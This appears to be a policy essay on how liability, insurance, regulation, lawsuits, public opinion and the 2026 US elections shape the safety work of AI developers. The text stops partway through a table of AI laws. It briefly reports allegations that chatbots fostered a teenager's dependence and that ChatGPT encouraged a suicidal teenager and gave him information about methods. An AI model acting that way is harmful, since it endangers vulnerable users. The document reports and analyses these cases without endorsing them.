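Under liability law, a company chooses its own precautions, while under regulation, regulators tell it beforehand which ones to take. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell proposed four tests for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. The table applies these tests to two kinds of AI accident.

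| Test | A chatbot gives wrong refund advice | An AI system causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The company, which can read the chatbot's conversations | The developer knows its model best, but a government may know more about weapons and attackers |
| Could the company pay? | Yes, easily | No |
| Might it escape a suit? | Often, because few people sue over a few hundred dollars | Quite possibly, if nobody can trace the harm to one company |
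| What does each system cost to run? | Courts deal only with failures, while inspectors would have to check every chatbot | Inspecting a few frontier developers costs very little compared with the harm |

The tests mostly favour liability for the chatbot and regulation for the catastrophe, but even for the chatbot, liability alone is weak. If only one wronged customer in ten sues and each wins just what they lost, the company pays for a tenth of the harm. Lost business may make up some of the difference. Shavell and another economist, Mitchell Polinsky, have argued that suits over dangerous products add little where customers would punish the seller anyway.

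Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) finds that it is generally best to use both liability and regulation. Regulators don't know enough about each company's risks to set the right standard for each one, and liability is too weak when companies can escape suits or can't pay damages. A rule can set a minimum for everyone, while the threat of a suit pushes companies that know they are unusually dangerous to do more.

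AI agents could make lawsuits easier to escape. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons. The user asked for something lawful and didn't know about the copying, and the developer can argue that it sells a general-purpose tool with many legitimate uses. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to examine the system's goals, what it could predict and its safeguards, and to trace them back to the people who chose them.

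Blame is easier to assign when the system is a simple chatbot. The tribunal in the Air Canada case had no difficulty holding the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. Assigning blame would be much harder for an accident involving agents from several companies, none of which intended or foresaw the result.

### A $10 billion company and a $1 trillion disaster

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. What it can expect to pay is

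chance of the harm × chance that the victims win × the smaller of the harm and the company's worth

Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance this year of causing a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm, and that the victims would certainly win in court. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company expects to pay only $100 million. The table shows what two precautions would be worth.

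| Precaution | Value to everyone | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Halving the chance of the disaster | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Halving the damage if it happens | $5 billion | Nothing |

The company would refuse to spend $100 million to halve the chance of the disaster, although the precaution would be worth 50 times its cost. It also has no financial reason to limit the damage, because a $500 billion disaster would bankrupt it just as a $1 trillion one would. Larger awards wouldn't help either, since the company can't lose more than its $10 billion.

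There is a small effect in the other direction. If a company goes bankrupt, its victims can't take the money it has already spent on precautions, so precautions cost its owners slightly less than they appear to. The discount is only about as large as the chance of the disaster, which is 1% here.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that when a small accident shows a developer was risking a disaster too large to pay for, courts should add punitive damages to reflect that risk. If a flaw usually causes a $10 million accident but causes the $1 trillion disaster one time in a hundred, the punitive damages for each small accident would have to be about $10 billion to cover the unpaid harm, which would take everything the developer has. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the ordinary damages, or $90 million here. And a court would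 have to guess how often the flaw would lead to disaster, which nobody may know.

The larger the disaster, the more AI companies would be judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages they owe. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout considers a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Using figures from the first half of 2025, he concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, while many start-ups would go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived by raising more money, if their investors didn't panic. Both have grown since, but no developer could pay for a disaster on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic.

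Trout doubts that the inability to pay is the main problem. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks the race for market share, the ease of copying safety research and the overconfidence of founders matter at least as much. That is a guess about two people's characters, but it fits the race models, in which developers keep racing even when they expect it to leave them worse off.

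### Insurers as inspectors

Insurance could make a company care about harm it can't pay for. Suppose the law required the $10 billion company to carry $20 billion of cover. With a 1% chance of disaster, a fair premium would be $200 million a year. A precaution that halved the chance would save the company $100 million in premiums, on top of the $50 million it already stood to gain. The company would therefore pay up to $150 million for the precaution, which is three times as much as before but still only 3% of its value to everyone.

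The example assumes that the insurer can see the precaution and lowers the premium to match. If it can't, insurance may make accidents more likely, because a company that no longer pays for its accidents has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to counter it in several ways:

- They leave the customer to pay part of each loss.
- They inspect the customer's operations and charge riskier customers more.
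- They refuse cover to customers who don't take certain precautions. Insurers that cover cyberattacks, for example, often insist that staff use more than a password to log in.
- They pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws.

Whether these efforts outweigh the moral hazard depends on who buys the insurance, what it covers and who sells it. Trout finds that insurers work harder to prevent losses when they have a few large customers than when they have thousands of small ones. They also work harder when a loss could be disastrous, because they can't wait for claims and learn from them. Specialist insurers are better at prevention than general ones, and mutual insurers, which belong to the companies they insure, are best. Competition between insurers can weaken prevention, since an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a cheaper rival.

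Liability law also affects whether insurers make AI safer. An insurer can reduce its losses by preventing harm or by helping its customer avoid blame, and some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who kept damaging information hidden. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it was careless, and courts often judge carelessness by what the rest of the industry does. An insurer that covers the whole industry may therefore prefer low standards. Strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, makes it harder for insurers to reduce their losses without preventing harm.

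The best evidence comes from pollution. Oil and gas producers in Texas could once go bankrupt and leave their leaking wells for the state to deal with. In the early 2000s Texas made them buy a form of insurance against this. Judson Boomhower's 2019 study, which Trout cites, found that small producers then polluted and produced less, and that most of their lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Another study Trout cites, by Yin, Kunreuther and White, found that leaks from underground fuel tanks became more than 20% less common when a state closed its public clean-up fund and tank owners had to turn to private insurers. But for frequent, minor pollution, insurance seems to have done little good and sometimes made companies more careless.

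Insurers used records of thousands of leaking wells and tanks to set prices, but they have no record of AI catastrophes. Trout's own case studies suggest that insurers price rare disasters fairly well once they know what to look for, as with nuclear accidents, but not kinds of loss they haven't foreseen, such as the September 11 attacks. Part of the improvement in Texas also came from forcing small producers out of the market. A similar requirement could reduce the number of AI developers, which would slow the race in some models but give the remaining developers more power.

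Trout concludes that insurance could do a lot to reduce the risk of AI catastrophes that hurt outsiders, but little to reduce everyday product failures, which companies already have reasons to fix. He doesn't expect this to happen without a law. His proposed law would require only the few most advanced developers to have at least $2 billion of cover against specific catastrophes, and they couldn't buy it from an insurance company they owned themselves. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover, at a yearly price of 6 to 10% of the sum insured. He expects them to refuse to cover more than about $500 million, so developers would have to form a mutual insurer or the government would have to make insurance companies share the risk.

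Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the idea, though it did not fund the research. His $2 billion would cover 0.2% of a $1 trillion disaster, so the premium would reflect little of the harm. Most of the benefit would have to come from inspectors who understood AI and could threaten to withdraw cover.

### What insurers leave out

Most existing insurance policies don't mention AI, and brokers have generally expected them to cover small failures such as false answers. Insurers have begun adding AI exclusions. Verisk, which supplies standard wording to American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. Catastrophes were largely uninsured already, since policies almost always exclude war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

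An insurance exclusion makes the company bear the loss itself. A large company that can pay may become more careful. A small one that can't pay loses an insurer that might have inspected it, and its victims lose the compensation the insurer would have paid.

Exclusions could also lead to more safety work by creating demand for separate AI policies. Business customers usually require a developer to carry general liability and cyber insurance, so a developer that loses part of its cover may have to buy that part separately, and the new insurer can demand tests or safeguards first. But an insurer entering a new market may prefer to sell cheap policies with low limits and wait to see what goes wrong. Trout expects this to happen if a law requires only about $100 million of cover for a wide range of AI accidents.

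### Does it matter who pays?

A court or legislature must also decide whether the developer or the deployer should pay when a chatbot built on someone else's model causes harm. Tsoy's main model leaves accident costs with deployers, but Tsoy finds a similar outcome when the developer is liable instead, even though the developer's safety training helps every deployer.

Suppose accidents cost $50 for every 1,000 conversations, and the developer and deployer split the gains from their deal equally. If the law makes the developer pay the $50 instead of the deployer, the developer raises its fee by $50 and neither is better or worse off.

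Now suppose the developer could cut accident costs to $30. If the deployer is liable, it will pay $10 more for the safer model, which is half the $20 saving. If the developer is liable, it saves $20 on accidents but has to lower its fee by $10. The developer gains $10 either way, so it will spend the same amount on safety.

The result changes if the law makes companies pay for harm that none of them paid for before. Suppose the same accidents also do $100 of harm to strangers, and the developer's training would reduce that harm by $40. Once either company is liable for it, the safer model saves the two companies a total of $60 instead of $20, and the developer's share rises from $10 to $30. The developer's safety budget can therefore depend more on how much harm the law covers than on which company is liable.

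This holds only if fees are free to adjust and whoever is liable can pay. A small deployer may be unable to compensate victims whom a large developer could. A deployer that no longer pays for accidents also has no reason to prevent them, unless its contract with the developer gives it one.

### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive covers software, including AI systems, whether it comes inside a device or runs over the internet.

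An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Because this is hard to prove for a complicated system, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If proof would still be excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link, as long as the claimant shows that what is presumed is likely. A developer can be liable for a model that a deployer builds into its own product, and neither company can use its contract with the customer to avoid liability.

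In Shavell's terms, the directive makes it harder for companies to escape a suit. It doesn't address companies that can't pay, because it doesn't require them to carry insurance.

The directive also covers only some kinds of harm. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial losses. A European in Jake Moffatt's position, misled by a chatbot into paying too much for a flight, would have to rely on other laws. Companies can't claim at all. In many countries a company can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may protect it from liability for some of the most novel AI failures. The European Commission proposed a separate law to help people harmed by AI sue for carelessness, but withdrew it in 2025.

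The directive gives developers more reason to prevent physical and psychological harm to identifiable people than any other kind of harm. It's too early to know whether it will lead them to do more of this work.

### Two families and two chatbots

American families have already sued over this kind of harm. Megan Garcia sued Character.ai in a federal court in Florida on 22 October 2024, about eight months after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that its chatbots had made him dangerously dependent on them. The company announced new protections for minors the day she sued. It announced a separate model for teenagers in December, three days after two families in Texas sued.

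In May 2025 the judge in Florida let most of Garcia's case go ahead, including her claim that the app was a defective product. On 29 October Character.ai announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots within a month. It agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in January 2026.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him information about methods. OpenAI responded that day, acknowledging that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations and promising parental controls, which it released on 29 September.

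In both cases the company changed its product after the family sued, but it is hard to credit the lawsuits alone. No court had awarded the families any money by then. Character.ai can't have designed its first protections on the day Garcia sued, so the suit probably affected when they appeared more than whether they did. OpenAI had released GPT-5, which was better at recognising distress, almost three weeks before the Raines sued.

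Politicians and reporters were also pressing the companies. Before Character.ai barred teenagers, the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from it and six other companies about how they protected children, and California had passed a law on companion chatbots. Two senators had introduced a bill the day before to keep such chatbots away from minors. In its announcement, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators.

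Publicity and political attention can evidently change a product quickly without a victim suing. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. A senator opened an investigation the next day, and about two weeks later Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm when talking to teenagers.

But much of the attention to Character.ai and OpenAI came from the lawsuits. The complaints put the teenagers' conversations with the chatbots on the public record, and Garcia and Matthew Raine both testified to a Senate committee in September 2025. The suits probably did more by informing the public than by threatening the companies' finances. A company may also still have to defend its product in court after reporters have stopped covering the story.

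### Meta's $17 billion settlement

The largest recent settlement over harm to young users concerns social media, not AI. On 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. These governments had accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to keep children hooked, misleading the public about the danger and illegally collecting data on children under 13. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

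Meta must also change its products. California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms:

- Users under 18 get two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits.
- Meta must stop sending them notifications at night and during school hours, and must hide the number of likes from them.
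- It must find and remove children under 13.
- It must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.
- An independent auditor will check that it complies, and can take concerns directly to the states.

The states said the deal needed court approval, which came the same day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Meta has four to six months to introduce the protections for teenagers and a year to improve its age checks, according to *AG Campbell reaches landmark settlement with Meta that requires design changes*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. It will therefore take some time to tell whether the changes help.

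Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years, or about $1.7 billion a year, which is less than 1% of the $201 billion it took in during 2025. Some of that money isn't guaranteed. Minnesota, for example, will get at least $214 million and at most $307 million, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children*, 2026). The limits on use may cost Meta more than the payments, because it earns money from the time people spend on its apps.

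Competition could have made Meta reluctant to accept those limits, since teenagers who run out of time on Instagram can go to another app. The settlement partly deals with this by cutting Meta's daily limit to one hour and extending its night-time block to nine hours only if other platforms agree to similar terms. AI developers that say they would slow down if their rivals did could make the same kind of conditional promise, and a court could enforce it.

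The states' case against Meta took almost three years to settle. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) traces it to newspaper reports in 2021 that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers. A group of states investigated, and 29 of them sued in October 2023. Meta introduced separate accounts for teenagers during the case, though child-safety experts and some former employees called its safety features window dressing. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta in a similar case (Leib, 2026, *Meta hit with $375 million verdict in New Mexico child safety case*). The states' own trial began on 18 August, and Meta settled eight days later.

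Meta reached the agreement only once it was on trial and its chief executive was due to testify, which suggests that the prospect of a verdict mattered more than five years of bad publicity. But the case was brought by the states' attorneys general, most of whom are elected, and they sought penalties for breaking consumer and privacy laws, so it is closer to democratic pressure than to the private lawsuits that make liability a market incentive. The families suing AI companies have no comparable power to investigate, and AI can change a great deal in five years.

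## Does public concern reach AI companies?

The states that sued Meta used existing consumer and privacy laws. Few laws cover the rarer dangers from frontier AI, so a worried public can restrain developers only if legislators pass new ones. For that to happen, voters must care enough about AI to reward or punish candidates over it. The winners must then agree on a bill, and in the United States the president must sign it.

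### What people want

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Someone can think that and still dislike every proposed rule, so researchers also ask people to choose between policies.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Their conjoint experiment worked like Zou's choices between invented subscription plans. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology companies would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

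| Feature | Overall preference | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Safety over innovation, by 12 percentage points | No statistically significant preference in China |
| Who writes the rules | Governments over companies, by about 3 points | Brazilians slightly preferred companies; Indians and South Africans had no clear preference |
| Where they apply | International over national, by about 3 points | Chinese preferred national rules; Americans had no clear preference |

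In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so those pairs can't reveal a preference between purposes. In the rest, a 12-point gap means people chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time. The 3-point gap means people chose government rules over company ones only about 53% of the time, and they had no clear preference between the two for AI in the workplace.

The experiment's proposals involved no trade-offs, such as more expensive products or slower medical research, so it can't show how much people would give up for safety. Political ideology made no difference to the results, but people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable favoured safety more strongly. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with nuclear power, where public opinion has shifted sharply after accidents.

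*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports much larger majorities from an online survey of 1,007 likely American voters in June. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and it mostly asked people to choose between two policies. In one question, 78% chose mandatory safety standards and 8% chose no regulation. Few people would choose the second option as it was described, because it left users responsible for any illegal activity, while the standards had to stop AI from helping to make biological weapons or evading human control.

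Answers to forced-choice questions depend heavily on the alternative offered. When the institute offered a ban on models more powerful than today's, 63% preferred it to no regulation, but only 21% preferred it to mandatory standards. A campaigner could therefore cite the same survey for or against the claim that most Americans want a ban. Support for banning a local data centre likewise fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with safeguards.

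The survey also found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. That question used an agree-or-disagree format, which tends to inflate agreement. Across eight questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78%, and opposition never exceeded a quarter. The wording can explain much of the majority's size, but there would probably still be a majority with different wording, especially since the seven-country experiment, which had no such sponsor, produced results in the same direction.

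### Do voters care enough?

Few people gave AI as a main reason for voting in November's US midterm congressional elections. Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reports that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found AI at the bottom of the list of reasons, at 1%. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News poll in which 3% called AI data centres the country's most important issue.

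In exit polls, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters can call any number of issues major, even though they can name only one as their top issue. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that even more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. They write for the Center for AI Safety, which has an interest in crediting AI with the result, but they call its effect on the congressional races unclear.

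How people voted is better evidence. Most Republicans opposed having a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). When voters could decide on data centres separately from candidates, they approved 27 local measures against them and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped to build them. The industry's side won only one of the 41 contests, in Harwood, North Dakota.

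The United States doesn't hold national referendums, so Americans can't vote directly on the safety of frontier models. They have to choose between candidates who also have a party and positions on everything else, and an issue that ranks tenth in importance will rarely change that choice.

Politicians may respond to public opinion before it loses them votes. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser, told a Newsweek webinar that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. One explanation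 is that candidates in both parties had turned against data centres, so opposing them no longer set anyone apart. If so, public opinion had already influenced candidates in a way that doesn't appear in the election results.

### Two sides with AI money

Much of the campaign money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest on the industry's side, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. Supporters of regulation expected to be heavily outspent.

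Super PACs on the side that favours more regulation spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million on the industry's side, according to a post-election count in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). In October, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates of both parties. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent. Its donors had also become more hesitant. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff.

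| Network | Who is behind it | What it wants | November results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Light regulation and one national law | Lost three competitive races and won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million | Binding rules with support from both parties | Its Democrats won, while its Republicans mostly lost |
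| Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers and teachers' unions | To make AI industry money harmful to candidates who take it | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic campaign veterans | The same | All six candidates it opposed lost |

These records are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Most of the candidates that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the spending is hard to separate from that wider shift. Both groups also count the defeat of Ohio senator Jon Husted as a success, so their 11 successes involve ten people.

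Public First backed candidates from both parties, so its results are a rough test of whether a candidate's position on AI mattered more than party. If it had, the group's Republicans should have done about as well as its Democrats. In Florida's 25th district, Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer, and Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won.

A super PAC can also achieve a high success rate by backing candidates who are already likely to win. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, whose strategy the AI groups partly copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general election was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her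 opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won the race.

A national swing between the parties matters less in a primary, where a party's own voters choose its candidate. The most expensive AI contest was the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's money may have helped defeat a co-author of a law the industry disliked, but the winning candidate didn't oppose such laws.

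The money may matter more as a deterrent to legislators. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor who gave to candidates in both parties, told Curi that he wanted to stop a rich and ruthless group from frightening politicians into silence. A senator who expects a $10 million attack for sponsoring a bill may never sponsor it, and election results would not show that effect. The industry's poor results in November should weaken the threat.

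The largest known source of the safety side's money was Anthropic, a developer with its own commercial interest in the rules, so the money was not simply public pressure on companies. In many races, voters were watching a dispute between Anthropic on one side and OpenAI's president and a group of investors on the other.

### Four plans for a federal law

The elections changed the prospects for AI legislation even though few people had based their vote on AI. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress. The day after the vote, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Congress would pass a strong AI law within the first few months of 2027. If Democrats ended up with 56 Senate seats, they would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require.

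A voter who chose a Democrat because of food prices therefore also helped elect someone more likely to regulate AI. This is an unreliable way for public opinion to reach developers, because a swing to the other party over food prices would have had the opposite effect, whatever voters thought about AI.

The president can also veto a bill. Hashim thinks Donald Trump might sign one after such a defeat, though Trump has rejected a slowdown in AI development. Even the largest majorities Hashim thinks possible, 56 senators and 261 representatives, are well short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto.

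By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the newsletter Transformer, explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic had been circulating a fourth proposal confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) describes the bill's terms.

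| Proposal | How the government could stop a model | Other main terms | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Representative Lori Trahan | The regulator could block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards | Stronger state laws would survive |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | An advanced model would need approval before release | | Stronger state laws would survive |
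| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | The regulator could block a dangerous model and require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside companies; developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Stronger state laws would survive |
| Anthropic's bill | The government would have to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent | Evaluators would not need a licence | Some state laws would not survive |

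An important difference between the two bills is that the MONITOR Act would put the burden of proof on the developer, while Anthropic's bill would put it on the government. Suppose tests suggest a 5% chance that a new model would help someone cause a catastrophe, but nobody knows who or when. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would have to satisfy the regulator before releasing the model, so doubt would count against release. Under Anthropic's bill, the government would have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent, and a 5% chance at an unknown date might not be enough to stop the release.

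That difference also affects who pays for more safety work. A developer that can't sell its model without approval has a strong reason to produce convincing tests quickly. If the government instead has to prove that the model is dangerous, it needs its own evaluators and access to the model. The developer then gains little by looking for problems that could be used against it in court. But requiring approval could keep useful models from the public if the regulator is slow or overcautious.

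The SAFE AI Act would affect a company's decisions the most. Its liability provision covers harm to third parties, which customers have little reason to pay to prevent. However, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and the industry releases several generations of models in that time.

### Should a federal law override state laws?

The dispute over preemption, where federal law overrides state law, is partly about whether federal rules should be a minimum or a maximum. California can demand more than Congress does if the federal rules are only a minimum. A weak federal law that sets a maximum can leave people with less protection than they had before it passed.

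Leading the Future wants one national set of rules, and the argument for it is reasonable. Developers sell the same model in every state, and 50 sets of tests and reports could take up staff time without making anyone safer. Developers are also unlikely to train a separate model for a large state such as California, so that state can in practice set the rules for the whole country, even though voters elsewhere have no say in its laws.

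Supporters of state laws reply that states have acted faster than Congress. California and New York had already placed duties on developers while Congress was still debating its bills. States can also try different rules and learn from one another's mistakes. If Congress overrode state laws and then failed to update its own, the states could not fill the gap.

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 16% of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Another 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 50% would let them do so until Congress passes a law. The institute adds these last two groups together and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. But people in the 50% group might well accept preemption as part of a strong federal law. The survey didn't ask about that bargain, which is close to the one Congress would have to consider.

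Supporters of regulation can use the issue to bargain, because companies that want a single national standard might accept a stricter one to get it. Safety advocates thought Anthropic's bill offered a poor exchange, because it would have overridden some state laws in return for federal powers they considered weaker than those in the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The three congressional proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, so a company that supports them would get national rules without getting a uniform standard.

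### Why would a company ask for rules?

Developers that fear a catastrophe have a reason to want regulation, because in the race models they would all do better under a common limit. Four leading American AI companies endorsed a possible pause in September 2026, which fits this explanation.

Critics see the push for AI oversight as an attempt to hold back competitors. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, the Axios journalist Bradley Olson (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has repeatedly dismissed it as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve their lead. The timing also invites suspicion. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) notes that the large American developers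 are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage.

Rules can burden small companies more because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If testing and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million. The large company could gain from the rule even if the rule made nobody safer. If the rule applied only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, as some provisions of the California and New York laws do, the small company would pay nothing and the large one would gain no advantage over it.

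The details of a proposal are therefore better evidence of motive than a company's support for regulation. A company that wanted to burden start-ups would favour expensive requirements for everyone. Anthropic's bill doesn't look much like such a proposal, since it would have let evaluators work without a licence and made it hard to block models. It looks more like an attempt to replace some state laws with lighter federal ones, although Anthropic may have thought that nothing stronger could pass.

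The suspicion is more plausible for models whose weights anyone can download. Many American businesses use these models to save money and avoid depending on a frontier developer, and most of the best ones are Chinese. Olson points out that China is unlikely to join a voluntary slowdown, so controls could lead to restrictions on Chinese models. Those restrictions would remove some of the frontier developers' cheapest competitors. But the restrictions might also be necessary, because a developer can't withdraw a downloadable model after discovering that it is dangerous.

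A company can sincerely want a rule that also helps its business. The investor Gavin Baker told his followers that Dario Amodei was surely sincere in proposing new rules, and that they would also be good for Anthropic's business. For the public, the more useful question is whether a rule would reduce the danger enough to justify its drawbacks, including weaker competition. Mixed motives are a good reason to let someone other than the leading developers choose the thresholds and evaluators. Critics already object to METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic has suggested as an outside evaluator, because of its financial and personal ties to the company.

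### Electricity bills and rare disasters

Even if public pressure leads Congress to act, it may be aimed at the wrong dangers. The most successful public campaign about AI in 2026 was against data centres, and voters' complaints included electricity prices, water use and environmental damage. Those are real problems, but reducing them doesn't make a model less likely to help an attacker or escape human control.

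Suppose a data centre adds $20 a month to the electricity bills of 100,000 households. That comes to $24 million a year, and every household can see its share. Now suppose AI has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm. The expected cost is $1 billion a year, about 40 times as much, but there is a 99% chance that no such disaster happens in the next ten years. A politician who lowers the bills can take credit at the next election, while one who halves the chance of the disaster will probably have no visible result to point to.

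Limits on data centres could affect severe risks indirectly, even though voters worried about their water supply were not considering that effect. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that temporary bans might affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Less computing power would slow AI development, but in the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, the effect on safety depends on the number of developers.

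People do worry about larger dangers when asked. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 84% agreed that losing control of AI was a serious risk that Congress should address, and 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they could show that they could control it. The institute is a campaigning group and asked people to agree or disagree, so the true figures are probably lower, but the bias would have to be very large for them to be below half. The main federal proposals also deal with dangerous models rather than electricity bills, although electricity bills gave voters a more immediate reason to be angry.

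Public anger can help experts and campaigners pass laws about dangers that most voters rarely think about. Mamo said the voters he heard "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing" but felt that the world was moving out of their control. Legislators therefore have a lot of freedom in how they interpret the public's concern. They could use it to require tests for catastrophic risks, or to pass popular measures that don't affect frontier models.

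It is harder for the public to influence how a law is enforced than whether it passes. Voters will see a data centre go up if their council breaks its promise to block it, but they may not find out that a regulator approved models without testing them properly until one of the models causes serious harm.

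## What do safety laws change, and can they backfire?

Several AI laws are now in force and there is some evidence of their effects, though voters may struggle to tell how well officials enforce such laws. Most of them require developers to publish safety plans and report serious accidents, but let each developer decide how much testing is enough. China's rules go further and set pass marks for a chatbot's answers.

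### What the laws require

The thresholds below count the calculations a developer uses to train a model.

| Rules | Who has to comply | Main duties | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers of models that generate language and took over 10²³ calculations to train; extra duties for the most advanced, normally above 10²⁵ | Document the model; for the most advanced, also test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
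| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish risk assessments; report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
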